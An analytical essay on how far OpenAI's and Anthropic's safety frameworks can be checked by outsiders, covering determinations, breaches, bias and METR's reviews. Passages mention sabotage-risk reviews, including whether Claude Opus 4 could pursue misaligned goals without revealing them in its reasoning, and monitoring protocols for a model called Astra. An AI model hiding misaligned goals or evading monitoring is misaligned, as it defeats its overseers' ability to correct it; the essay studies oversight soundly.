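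They applied this to the powers that OpenAI's framework gives the company's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They found that the framework requests evaluations in only 3 of the 24 categories in a standard catalogue of AI risks, and demands them in none. The chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group, and the group has no power to block this. The board can reverse a decision, but they class its oversight as another request. They conclude that the framework does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk.

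Part of their reasoning is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every written policy, including one made up entirely of fact-based clauses, and it doesn't make a policy's commitments unfalsifiable. Nothing in the document guarantees that Anthropic will keep its promise to publish regular Risk Reports, but the promise is easy to falsify because everyone can see whether the company publishes them.

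The finding about the chief executive matters more for falsifiability. Because leadership may decide without the SAG, an outsider could prove that the group never met, or that it opposed a release, without proving a breach.

Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one framework and did not systematically analyse its legal context. California's law on following published frameworks took effect a few months later.

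### Duties that apply whatever the company concludes

The first premise is true of the clauses that decide whether a company may release a model, but not of many of the surrounding clauses. Mowshowitz himself lists the commitments in Anthropic's new policy that seem to matter most: regular Risk Reports, a published roadmap of safety goals, and points at which senior officers, the board or the trust can veto a decision. If Anthropic has not published a Risk Report by mid-February 2027, it will be late, however favourably it judges its models.

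An approval is harder for the public to see, but minutes still record that it happened and when. For example, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the risks from other developers' models play a "major role" in the case for going ahead. An investigator could easily establish whether they voted, but the company could argue that the role was not major enough to require a vote.

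One clause in OpenAI's framework combines a judgment with a public duty. OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level and OpenAI judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Outsiders could not easily test OpenAI's judgment of the overall risk, but they could show a breach if they discovered that it had lowered its safeguards in response to a competitor without saying so.

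Most of these observable duties concern what the company publishes and who approves it. A company could fulfill all of them and still release a far too dangerous model, so the first premise holds for the highest-stakes decisions.

### What outsiders can learn about a conclusion

A determination is a formal act that leaves documents, such as OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, but the second premise treats it like a private thought. An investigator would find these documents missing if a company had released a model without making a determination, and the documents might also show that a company had ignored its own unfavourable conclusion.

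The people involved could also act as witnesses, if they feel able to speak. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for protecting staff who raise concerns. At the time, it promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, protection from retaliation, and no agreements that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblowing policy but did not commit in its framework to not retaliating. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. These scores cover only written promises, and employees might be safer or less safe in practice.

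Outsiders have sometimes learned what a company thought in private. METR could see that Anthropic was less certain about the pace of AI progress than the public version of its August Risk Report suggested, but only because Anthropic had given METR the unredacted version.

The unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach shows how little outsiders may learn otherwise. OpenAI (2026) described it as a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and said the model had since been deactivated and encrypted. The company promised to take the matter to the SAG and the board's safety committee under its framework. Outsiders had to infer from OpenAI's later statement about Astra that the company had not rated the prototype Critical.

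A company can also publish its conclusion, as OpenAI did on 7 August, the day after it decided that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Critics could then compare OpenAI's conduct with its own statement instead of guessing what it believed, which made the clause much more like a fact-based one.

On 18 August, OpenAI set out what it now required, including monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. This rule relies on staff judgment, but it has a time limit and a default, so a reviewer could use the company's logs to check whether staff followed it.

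If a conclusion is binding, a company has a reason to avoid reaching or publishing it. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky considers it an advantage that Anthropic's Risk Reports cannot block a release, because staff are then more likely to write them honestly. If he is right, reports may be more informative the less they constrain the company.

The second premise is therefore false in general, although it is nearly true for a member of the public on the day of a release. Alaga and colleagues (2024) make the same point about frameworks as a whole in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, writing that outsiders can hardly know whether a company has implemented its framework.

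### Whether every release fits a favourable conclusion

Almost any action is consistent with some innocent belief. A driver who ran a red light may have thought it was green. Courts still decide what people believed by looking at more than the action itself, for instance when deciding whether someone used a power under a contract in good faith.

The third premise is only about the deployment, but the conclusion covers everything an outsider might discover. To support that conclusion, the premise would have to be that any deployment, taken together with the company's records and earlier statements, is consistent with a favourable judgment. That premise is false, because a company can contradict itself. If OpenAI had released Astra in mid-August without extra safeguards and claimed to have ruled out the Critical level all along, its own announcement would have refuted that claim.

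The reasons a company gives for one model also limit what it can plausibly say about the next. OpenAI supported its finding on Astra with complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. If a later model carried out similar attacks and OpenAI rated it only High, critics could ask what had changed. But a new framework would weaken that comparison, and OpenAI is rewriting its current one, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios.

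The standard also affects how many conclusions remain open. Alaga and colleagues want frameworks to be detailed enough for a third party to implement independently. Two teams with the same evidence would agree if they applied Anthropic's old six-month marker for reassessing a model. If they applied OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk, they could reach opposite verdicts without either misreading the rule, so a favourable conclusion is nearly always available.

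Companies sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions about what their models can do. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, but released it two days later after judging its safeguards sufficient. Unless the company has broken its rule, it has made this judgment about every model it releases, so the releases alone cannot show whether it would ever refuse to release one. Models it delays or withholds are better evidence. OpenAI reported that its stricter security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that its judgments sometimes constrain it, although it introduced those rules after a public and embarrassing breach.

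### Four different findings against a company

People who say that a company got a determination wrong can mean several things, each of which needs different proof. They can mean that the determination was false, that the company's evidence did not support it, that the company did not believe it, or that the company broke its commitment.

| Finding | What would prove it | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
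| The determination was false | Facts about the model or its safeguards | Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low" |
| The evidence did not support it | The company's reasons and data | Anthropic's February 2026 finding that the risk from automated research was "very low" |
| The company did not believe it | Internal records or testimony | No public case |
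| The company broke its commitment | The clause and the company's conduct | Anthropic's evaluations in 2024, which it finished three days late |

Anthropic has since corrected its rating for known weapons. There is no sign that it knew in February about the gap in its filters, so the determination was false but apparently sincere. METR's review of the finding on automated research shows that a company can also reach the right answer for inadequate reasons, so showing that its reasons were inadequate does not prove that the model was dangerous.

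OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol only High may be another false determination, but that depends on how disputed words in the definition of Critical are read. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that if the Hugging Face breach did not cross the line, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. He was in effect asking what would count as crossing it, which a falsifiable standard should specify.

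No public case shows that a company announced a determination it did not believe. The difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report comes closest, but the public statement matched the company's central estimate. The lack of cases is weak evidence of honesty, because proof of dishonesty would usually be in documents only the company holds.

The clearest breach, Anthropic's late evaluations, involved a fact-based clause, and the company disclosed it. No comparable case exists for a clause that depends purely on the company's judgment. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why a breach of such a clause would be harder to prove. Under the critics' reading of the clause, they only had to show that safeguards were missing, but OpenAI read the duty as also depending on the model's autonomy, which the company was much better placed to judge.

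An outsider could prove that a company had broken a judgment-based clause by showing that it had recorded an unfavourable conclusion and deployed anyway. If the clause allows deployment only after a favourable conclusion, showing that the company never reached one would also be enough. Ordinary documents could provide either kind of proof. Proving that a recorded favourable conclusion was insincere would be much harder, because it requires evidence of what the officers really thought.

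If a commitment depends on the company's own judgment, a company that makes a sincere mistake has still kept it. Showing that the company's determination was false or poorly supported therefore does not prove a breach, unless the wording also requires the company to have reasonable grounds for its belief.

The same distinction limits Mowshowitz's objection. Anthropic decides whether its own argument is good enough to proceed, but that decision does not make the argument sound. Once Anthropic publishes the argument, outsiders can find it weak, as METR did. Such a finding would show that the determination lacked support, which may embarrass the company and help regulators even if it does not prove a breach.

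### Scoring many determinations

Even if nobody can prove that a particular determination was careless, a long series of them might reveal a pattern. Similarly, one rainy day does not refute a forecast that gave rain a 5% chance, but if it rains on a quarter of such days, the forecaster is doing badly. A company could attach a probability to each determination, and outsiders could later count how often the company was wrong.

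Suppose a company releases a model every two months and rules out a dangerous capability in three areas each time, making 18 determinations a year. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the company should expect about one error a year. If the errors were independent, it would make four or more in only about 1% of years, so four errors in a year would strongly suggest overconfidence. But in practice the same staff use the same tests in all three areas, so one bad method could cause several errors at once.

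Somebody also has to establish the right answer, which can happen quickly. OpenAI reached a firm finding about Astra 25 days after its first announcement. But "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 90% chance, so nobody can score the announcement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scorers would first have to agree on what "hardened" means.

OpenAI's first framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area, whereas the current one has only the top two levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz regretted the change because the finer scale had let him compare his own ratings, such as Medium for GPT-4 Turbo in cybersecurity, with the company's. The lower levels also gave outsiders a record of how OpenAI's judgments changed as its models approached High, even if those levels played no operational part in its work, as the company said.

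Scoring works much less well for catastrophic risk because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the company is right and 90% if the critic is right, so ten such years would only slightly favour the company's estimate. Rejecting the critic's estimate at the usual 95% confidence level would take 299 years without a catastrophe. Pooling the records of ten similar companies with independent risks would shorten this to about 30 years, but the models would have changed greatly long before then.

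Safeguards also change the outcome that the scorer wants to observe. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections without knowing whether the model needed them. If no attack follows, the protections may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. But if a company wrongly rules out a capability, the error may come to light when somebody uses that capability. A score based on visible errors would therefore favour a company that declared every model dangerous, whether or not its judgments were accurate.

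Outsiders could get around some of this by scoring a company's predictions about more frequent events. A company could predict how long its filters will withstand expert attackers, what share of staged attacks its monitors will catch, or how the next model will score on a test. OpenAI already aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning, and an auditor could count how often it succeeds. A good record would make the company's other judgments more credible, but it would not show that the company had correctly estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on attackers and on failures that nobody has thought of.

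### The clauses for which the argument holds

Records, witnesses or the company's own statements might reveal a breach, so the argument fails if it claims that no observation ever could. A narrower version holds when a clause depends only on whether the company judges a risk acceptable and the framework does not limit what it may accept. Outsiders then cannot show a breach from the release and the reasons published with it, and proving later that the judgment was wrong would not prove that the company broke its commitment.

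The argument applies most clearly to the final decision to release a model. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", Anthropic's "justified by corresponding benefits" and Google DeepMind's acceptable residual risk all depend on the developer's own judgment. The companies differ in how much of their reasoning they publish, which affects how well outsiders can criticise a decision but not whether they can prove a breach.

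The argument is weaker for capability thresholds. Definitions such as that of OpenAI's Critical level are specific enough that other people can test a model against them once it is public. They may be able to show that a company's determination was false, but showing a breach would still require evidence of what the company had concluded. If the company publishes an unfavourable conclusion, as OpenAI did for Astra, outsiders only have to check whether it took the steps it had promised.

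The argument fails for commitments to specified safeguards, deadlines and approvals. Whether Anthropic's filters ran on its contractors' platforms was a question of fact, which the company answered by checking its own systems. An outsider might need access to those systems to check the answer, but would not need to know what anyone at Anthropic had believed.

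## Reasons to leave the decision to the developer, and the problem of bias

Commitments to specific safeguards and deadlines are much easier to check than commitments that leave the decision to the developer, yet Anthropic now makes fewer of them than it did at first. The people who argued for this change had spent years trying to make fixed rules work, but they also work for a company that earns money by releasing models.

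### What fixed rules cost

A company that writes a rule in advance has to describe a danger nobody has seen yet. In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. In Cotra's simple model, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about 20%, so a company held to the productivity reading would have declared the threshold crossed far too early.

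In May, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons to fit the threat better. Mowshowitz worries that the new threshold, based on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, leaves out other routes to such a weapon. Tests go out of date even faster than definitions. Once models have saturated a test, a rule that names it applies to every new model, whether or not the model is dangerous.

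Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, wants the most risk reduction a company can get per unit of "business pain". He thinks burdensome rules that achieve little cause a backlash and discredit the whole effort. He credits the old policy with a partial success in making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate to run the filters cheaply and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and he doubts this would have happened without something like the policy. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

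He thinks the old policy's effect on security was mixed. It concentrated work on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. He is not sure this was better than weaker protection against a wider range of threats. He concludes that targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's next level was not clearly defined, and it was not achievable either. It would probably have required protection against state attackers within about two years, and he saw no way to get there without something like a pause, possibly of several years.

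A rule with such severe consequences can also distort the finding that triggers it. According to GovAI's analysis, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could have forced it to stop. The company could have paused as promised, kept the promise but used an exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. The second version of the policy had widened the 2023 emergency exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. But relying on that exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. GovAI's analysts preferred dropping the promise, although they had first reacted badly to the change and still think it makes unacceptable releases more likely.

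Competition makes a fixed promise riskier, because a careful company that stops may lose its lead to a careless one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

The developer also knows the most and can act the fastest. OpenAI announced stricter controls on Astra within a day of its first finding about the model. METR needed eleven weeks to assess the pace of research at Anthropic, even with access to internal data. These advantages are a strong reason to let the developer decide when to add safeguards quickly, but a weaker reason to let it decide when to remove them or release a model, because those decisions can usually wait. Access to the facts also doesn't guarantee that a company looks at them. Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months that its contractors' traffic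 was unfiltered.

### Three days late

When Anthropic finished the evaluations three days late in 2024, it broke a rule but did little harm. Staff used the extra time to improve their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and Anthropic says this made the tests better. Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold yearly gain, and at that rate three days bring an improvement of about 2%. Enforcing the deadline would have made the evidence worse and added almost no safety.

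Two other lapses from the same review are harder to dismiss. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so they could have missed a dangerous ability. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin in its policy, a sixfold increase in effective compute. It had no method for predicting such a margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, but it was assessing its own mistakes. For these two, an outsider could not have confirmed that judgment without the test data.

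Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush. At the same ninefold yearly rate, models improve about 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six. A delay in which models would improve by 2% therefore helped to justify a much larger loosening of the rule. The longer interval may well have been sensible, but a harmless breach is poor evidence for it, because a two-week extension would also have prevented the breach.

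### How an interest in the answer affects judgment

The officers who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold run a company that usually benefits if they find that it has not. If they find that it has, the company may have to delay the launch by months and may lose customers. This can bias even honest officers, because people tend to look harder for faults in evidence they dislike.

Experiments with accountants show a similar effect. In one, described in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), researchers gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases with no clear right answer. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and the other half to imagine working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the company's accounts followed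 accepted principles.

These auditors had no real client and no fee to lose, so a real financial interest might have a larger effect. But AI developers also differ from the auditors in that many of their staff joined because they were worried about catastrophic risk, and a disaster would ruin the company too. The experiment shows that an interest can influence professional judgment, but it doesn't measure the effect at Anthropic or OpenAI.

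Another experiment suggests why deciding in advance might help. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had students read the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, in which the injured plaintiff wanted $100,000. The students predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement in pairs. When they learned their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

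A developer always knows that it would like to release its models, but when it writes a threshold, it does not yet know which wording or test will block a particular release. It can therefore choose the wording and the test more fairly than it could after seeing the results.

The same applies to methods of measurement. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and there are five reasonable ways to check, each with a 30% chance of wrongly showing that it has not. If the company picks one method in advance, its chance of a false all-clear is 30%. If it runs all five and then finds reasons to trust whichever result it prefers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, assuming the methods' errors are independent. In practice the errors would overlap, which would lower the figure. The company could easily come to believe the reasons it found for trusting the result it preferred.

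Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had this weakness, because the company followed up only on the answers that suggested higher risk. Its conclusion was probably right, but the procedure would have favored that conclusion even if it had been wrong.

Fixed rules and biased judgment therefore make opposite mistakes. The table uses invented figures for 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous.

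| Method of deciding | Dangerous models released | Harmless models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated fixed test | 1 | 40 |
| Unbiased judgment | 1 | 10 |
| Judgment biased towards release | 5 | 2 |

Karnofsky's case is strongest if developers' judgment is close to the second row, since the fixed test then causes 30 extra delays without preventing any dangerous releases. If their judgment is closer to the third row, the fixed test prevents four dangerous releases but causes 38 extra delays. The test is then better if releasing a dangerous model is more than 9.5 times as bad as delaying a harmless one. Models that could cause a catastrophe seem to meet this condition easily. Anthropic answers that delays also carry a catastrophic risk if a less careful developer takes the lead. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much safer the world is with Anthropic in front, which is another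 question in which Anthropic has an interest.

Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", and to make real sacrifices to do so. He would still let them relax their rules, because he argues that they would otherwise never dare to write strict ones. But he would demand much better evidence for a change than companies now do, especially when a model is waiting for release. In the same August 2026 post, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had made what seemed like good decisions about what to release and when, given what they knew at the time.

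These views are compatible. A company that judges well will usually do much the same with or without a commitment, so a run of good decisions is weak evidence about whether it needs one. The commitment matters when the company's judgment is bad, which the company may not recognise at the time. Karnofsky's point about incentives is still a reason to limit how severe the consequences are, because a rule that would stop a company for years puts great pressure on whoever decides whether it applies. A modest automatic consequence, such as a short delay and a published explanation, would create less pressure to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

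### Judgments that went against commercial interest

Developers' judgment does not always favour release. Anthropic has at least twice held back a model that its rules allowed it to sell. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

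Anthropic's framework did not require this delay on the grounds Amodei gave. The policy had never set a formal threshold for cyberattacks. It had only listed them as a capability under assessment, and the February rewrite removed that listing. The company therefore used its discretion to guard against a danger its rules did not cover, which is what defenders of discretion say it is for. The case also counts against the rules, because less careful managers could have released the same models in February without breaking any rule on cyberattacks.

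Answering criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Calvin's list of nine included the weaker commitments in the new policy and Anthropic's heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Amodei's decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Both lists are selective. Measuring bias would require looking at all the close decisions, including those where Anthropic considered a delay and rejected it.

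OpenAI's framework required some of the precautions the company took with Astra, but OpenAI tightened its controls before it had found the model to be at the Critical level, and so before the framework clearly required it to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's statement a few days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report.

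On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Separately, it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The six-week minimum applies only to the pretraining delay, though some headlines treated the two decisions as one. Customers can still use all the current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

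Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its model weights and improve the new model's alignment. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

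Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls these steps "voluntary and unilateral actions", and the policy supports that description. Anthropic's finding on automated research earlier that month did not oblige it to pause, and it must delay development only if it has a clear lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described six weeks as very substantial because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". This suggests that Anthropic did not think it had a clear lead. Since April, the policy has also stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it sees fit.

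The pause is evidence against the claim that a company free to decide will always choose speed, but not evidence that the framework restrains Anthropic, because nobody could have predicted the pause from the text. Anthropic would also break no commitment in the policy if it started training in January without having improved its security. Amodei's broader assurance has the same limit. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

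The commercial cost is uncertain as well. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but they may also have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic was also under pressure from protesters, former employees and a coalition that had declared it unsafe. Fortune (2026) had already described the two leading companies as competing to look safety-conscious without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

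A company that pauses general release can still use its best models internally, including for research on their successors. Anthropic will try, on its own, a 14-day wait before such internal use of a newly trained model that advances the frontier. Amodei, its chief executive, proposes a longer wait for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before companies use significantly more powerful models to develop the next ones.

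## Review by outsiders

People with no stake in a release may notice weaknesses in the case for it that a company's own officers overlook. An outside reviewer can check whether a determination follows from the reasons given and, if the company agrees, examine unpublished evidence. A reviewer can also produce new evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic fell from 1.9 times the earlier rate to 1.4 times when METR added other developers' models to its analysis. If the reviewer publishes a disagreement, employees, investors and governments can press the company about it.

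Company officials, not outside reviewers, make the final decision at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy does not require its officers to change or delay their plans if a reviewer objects. Any of the three companies could release a model without breaking its framework, even if an outside reviewer had called the model unacceptably dangerous.

### When Anthropic must obtain a review

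Anthropic describes external review of its Risk Reports as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The company says it will "work toward" having all reports reviewed. It must obtain a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", and both conditions depend on further judgments by Anthropic.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it meets the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic found that a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, the company could redact most of its report on that model without having to show a reviewer the full text.

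The officers have less control over the second condition, because the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can overrule them on it, and employees who see the unredacted text can complain that the public version leaves out too much. The policy does not give the board or the trust a similar power to overrule the officers on whether a model is highly capable.

Anthropic can therefore avoid a compulsory review in two ways. It can publish nearly everything, which lets outsiders assess the report themselves, or it can conclude that its models are below the threshold, which leaves the public with neither the evidence nor a guaranteed review. Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the threshold when it published its August 2026 Risk Report, but METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.

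The narrower rule, with its condition about redactions, probably applies even though another passage in the policy seems broader. That passage lists Anthropic's plans for models at the automated-research threshold, which include publishing Risk Reports "subject to external review by at least one" qualified outside party, with no condition about redactions. But the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

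The trust can also request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange one. This power does not depend on the officers' view of the model or the redactions, so it is the policy's best protection against a mistaken finding that a model is below the threshold. However, the review can be public or private, and the policy does not specify who chooses. A private review could help the trustees question the company, but the public might never learn what the reviewer found.

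### How a review proceeds

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work for it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there.

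Anthropic sends the reviewers the Risk Report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The officers ordinarily approve a report before the board and the trust receive it, so the comments could arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic may seek informal feedback from outsiders earlier, and says it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

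Reviewers see almost everything in the report. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and it says sensitivity alone is not enough reason to remove something. It can divide the sections among several reviewers according to their expertise, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. The policy guarantees access to the report but not to the data behind it, and Anthropic says only that it "expects" to spend some time answering follow-up questions.

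The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether the missing material affects any of their disagreements. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. They may criticise the report and how Anthropic treated them, but they may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture or size.

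### What METR could see and publish

METR has done most of the published reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions the argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

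The process improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9, and METR noted that Anthropic had addressed many of its earlier concerns. The main remaining disagreement between METR and Anthropic was over whether Opus 4 could pursue misaligned goals "instinctively", without revealing them in its written reasoning. METR thought this was possible but unlikely, and agreed that the risk was low.

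METR also saw redacted details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and agreed that the same risk argument covered both. Its agreement gave readers some independent evidence, unavailable in the public documents, that the models were similar. METR was not checking Anthropic's earlier decision to skip a full assessment of Opus 4.1.

METR (2026) again read an unredacted text for its next review, which covered Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The text included five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

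For its spring 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR gave Anthropic a general veto over publication. A confidentiality agreement also allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information. Anthropic used neither power, although METR had found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

A veto can distort the public record even if companies rarely use it. Suppose reviewers write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block half the critical ones. The public then sees two critical reviews out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way, so people would probably have noticed if nothing had been published. METR said it wanted companies in future reviews to control only redactions.

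The review also took much longer than the 30 days in Anthropic's policy. METR started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and had a full draft on 14 April, after 39 days. It published the review on 8 May. If Anthropic had waited for the result before making decisions, it would have had to delay them by two months or ask METR for a quicker, shallower review.

METR had far better access for its assessment that autumn. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held around fifteen interviews. According to Brinsa, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and the access was better than it expected. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

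This time Anthropic heavily used its right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It put a notice at the top of the assessment, described important redactions where they occurred, and included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Readers could therefore see which parts of the argument depended on hidden evidence but could not judge how strong that evidence was.

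The redactions matter more because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the assessment was worth having even with them. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

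Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had set out a stricter ideal in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, readers can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, can also form their own views.

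She also sees a benefit in companies learning from one another's safety practices. Anthropic's reason for the redactions shows where this becomes difficult. Details of how a company monitors its models would mostly help competitors make theirs safer, but details of how AI speeds up its research could help them go faster. A reviewer studying acceleration needs the details about research, so Anthropic is likely to redact most heavily the evidence needed to judge whether it has crossed its threshold.

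Cotra also doubts that verification is the right goal yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and produce new evidence. METR did this in its autumn assessment by estimating how fast Anthropic was progressing, instead of only checking whether Anthropic's own argument was sound.

### Evaluators inside the company

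In October 2026, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first to get this access, and says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does, and to publish reasoned conclusions where Anthropic will not publish the evidence.

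METR's six-member team has company laptops, office space and internal tools at Anthropic. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

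The team also has stronger rights to publish than METR had in earlier reviews.

| | Spring 2026 review | Autumn 2026 assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Extra documents and written answers | Extensive internal data and interviews | Internal tools, and staff whom Anthropic encourages to share information |
| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes, entirely | Not the top-level conclusions | No |
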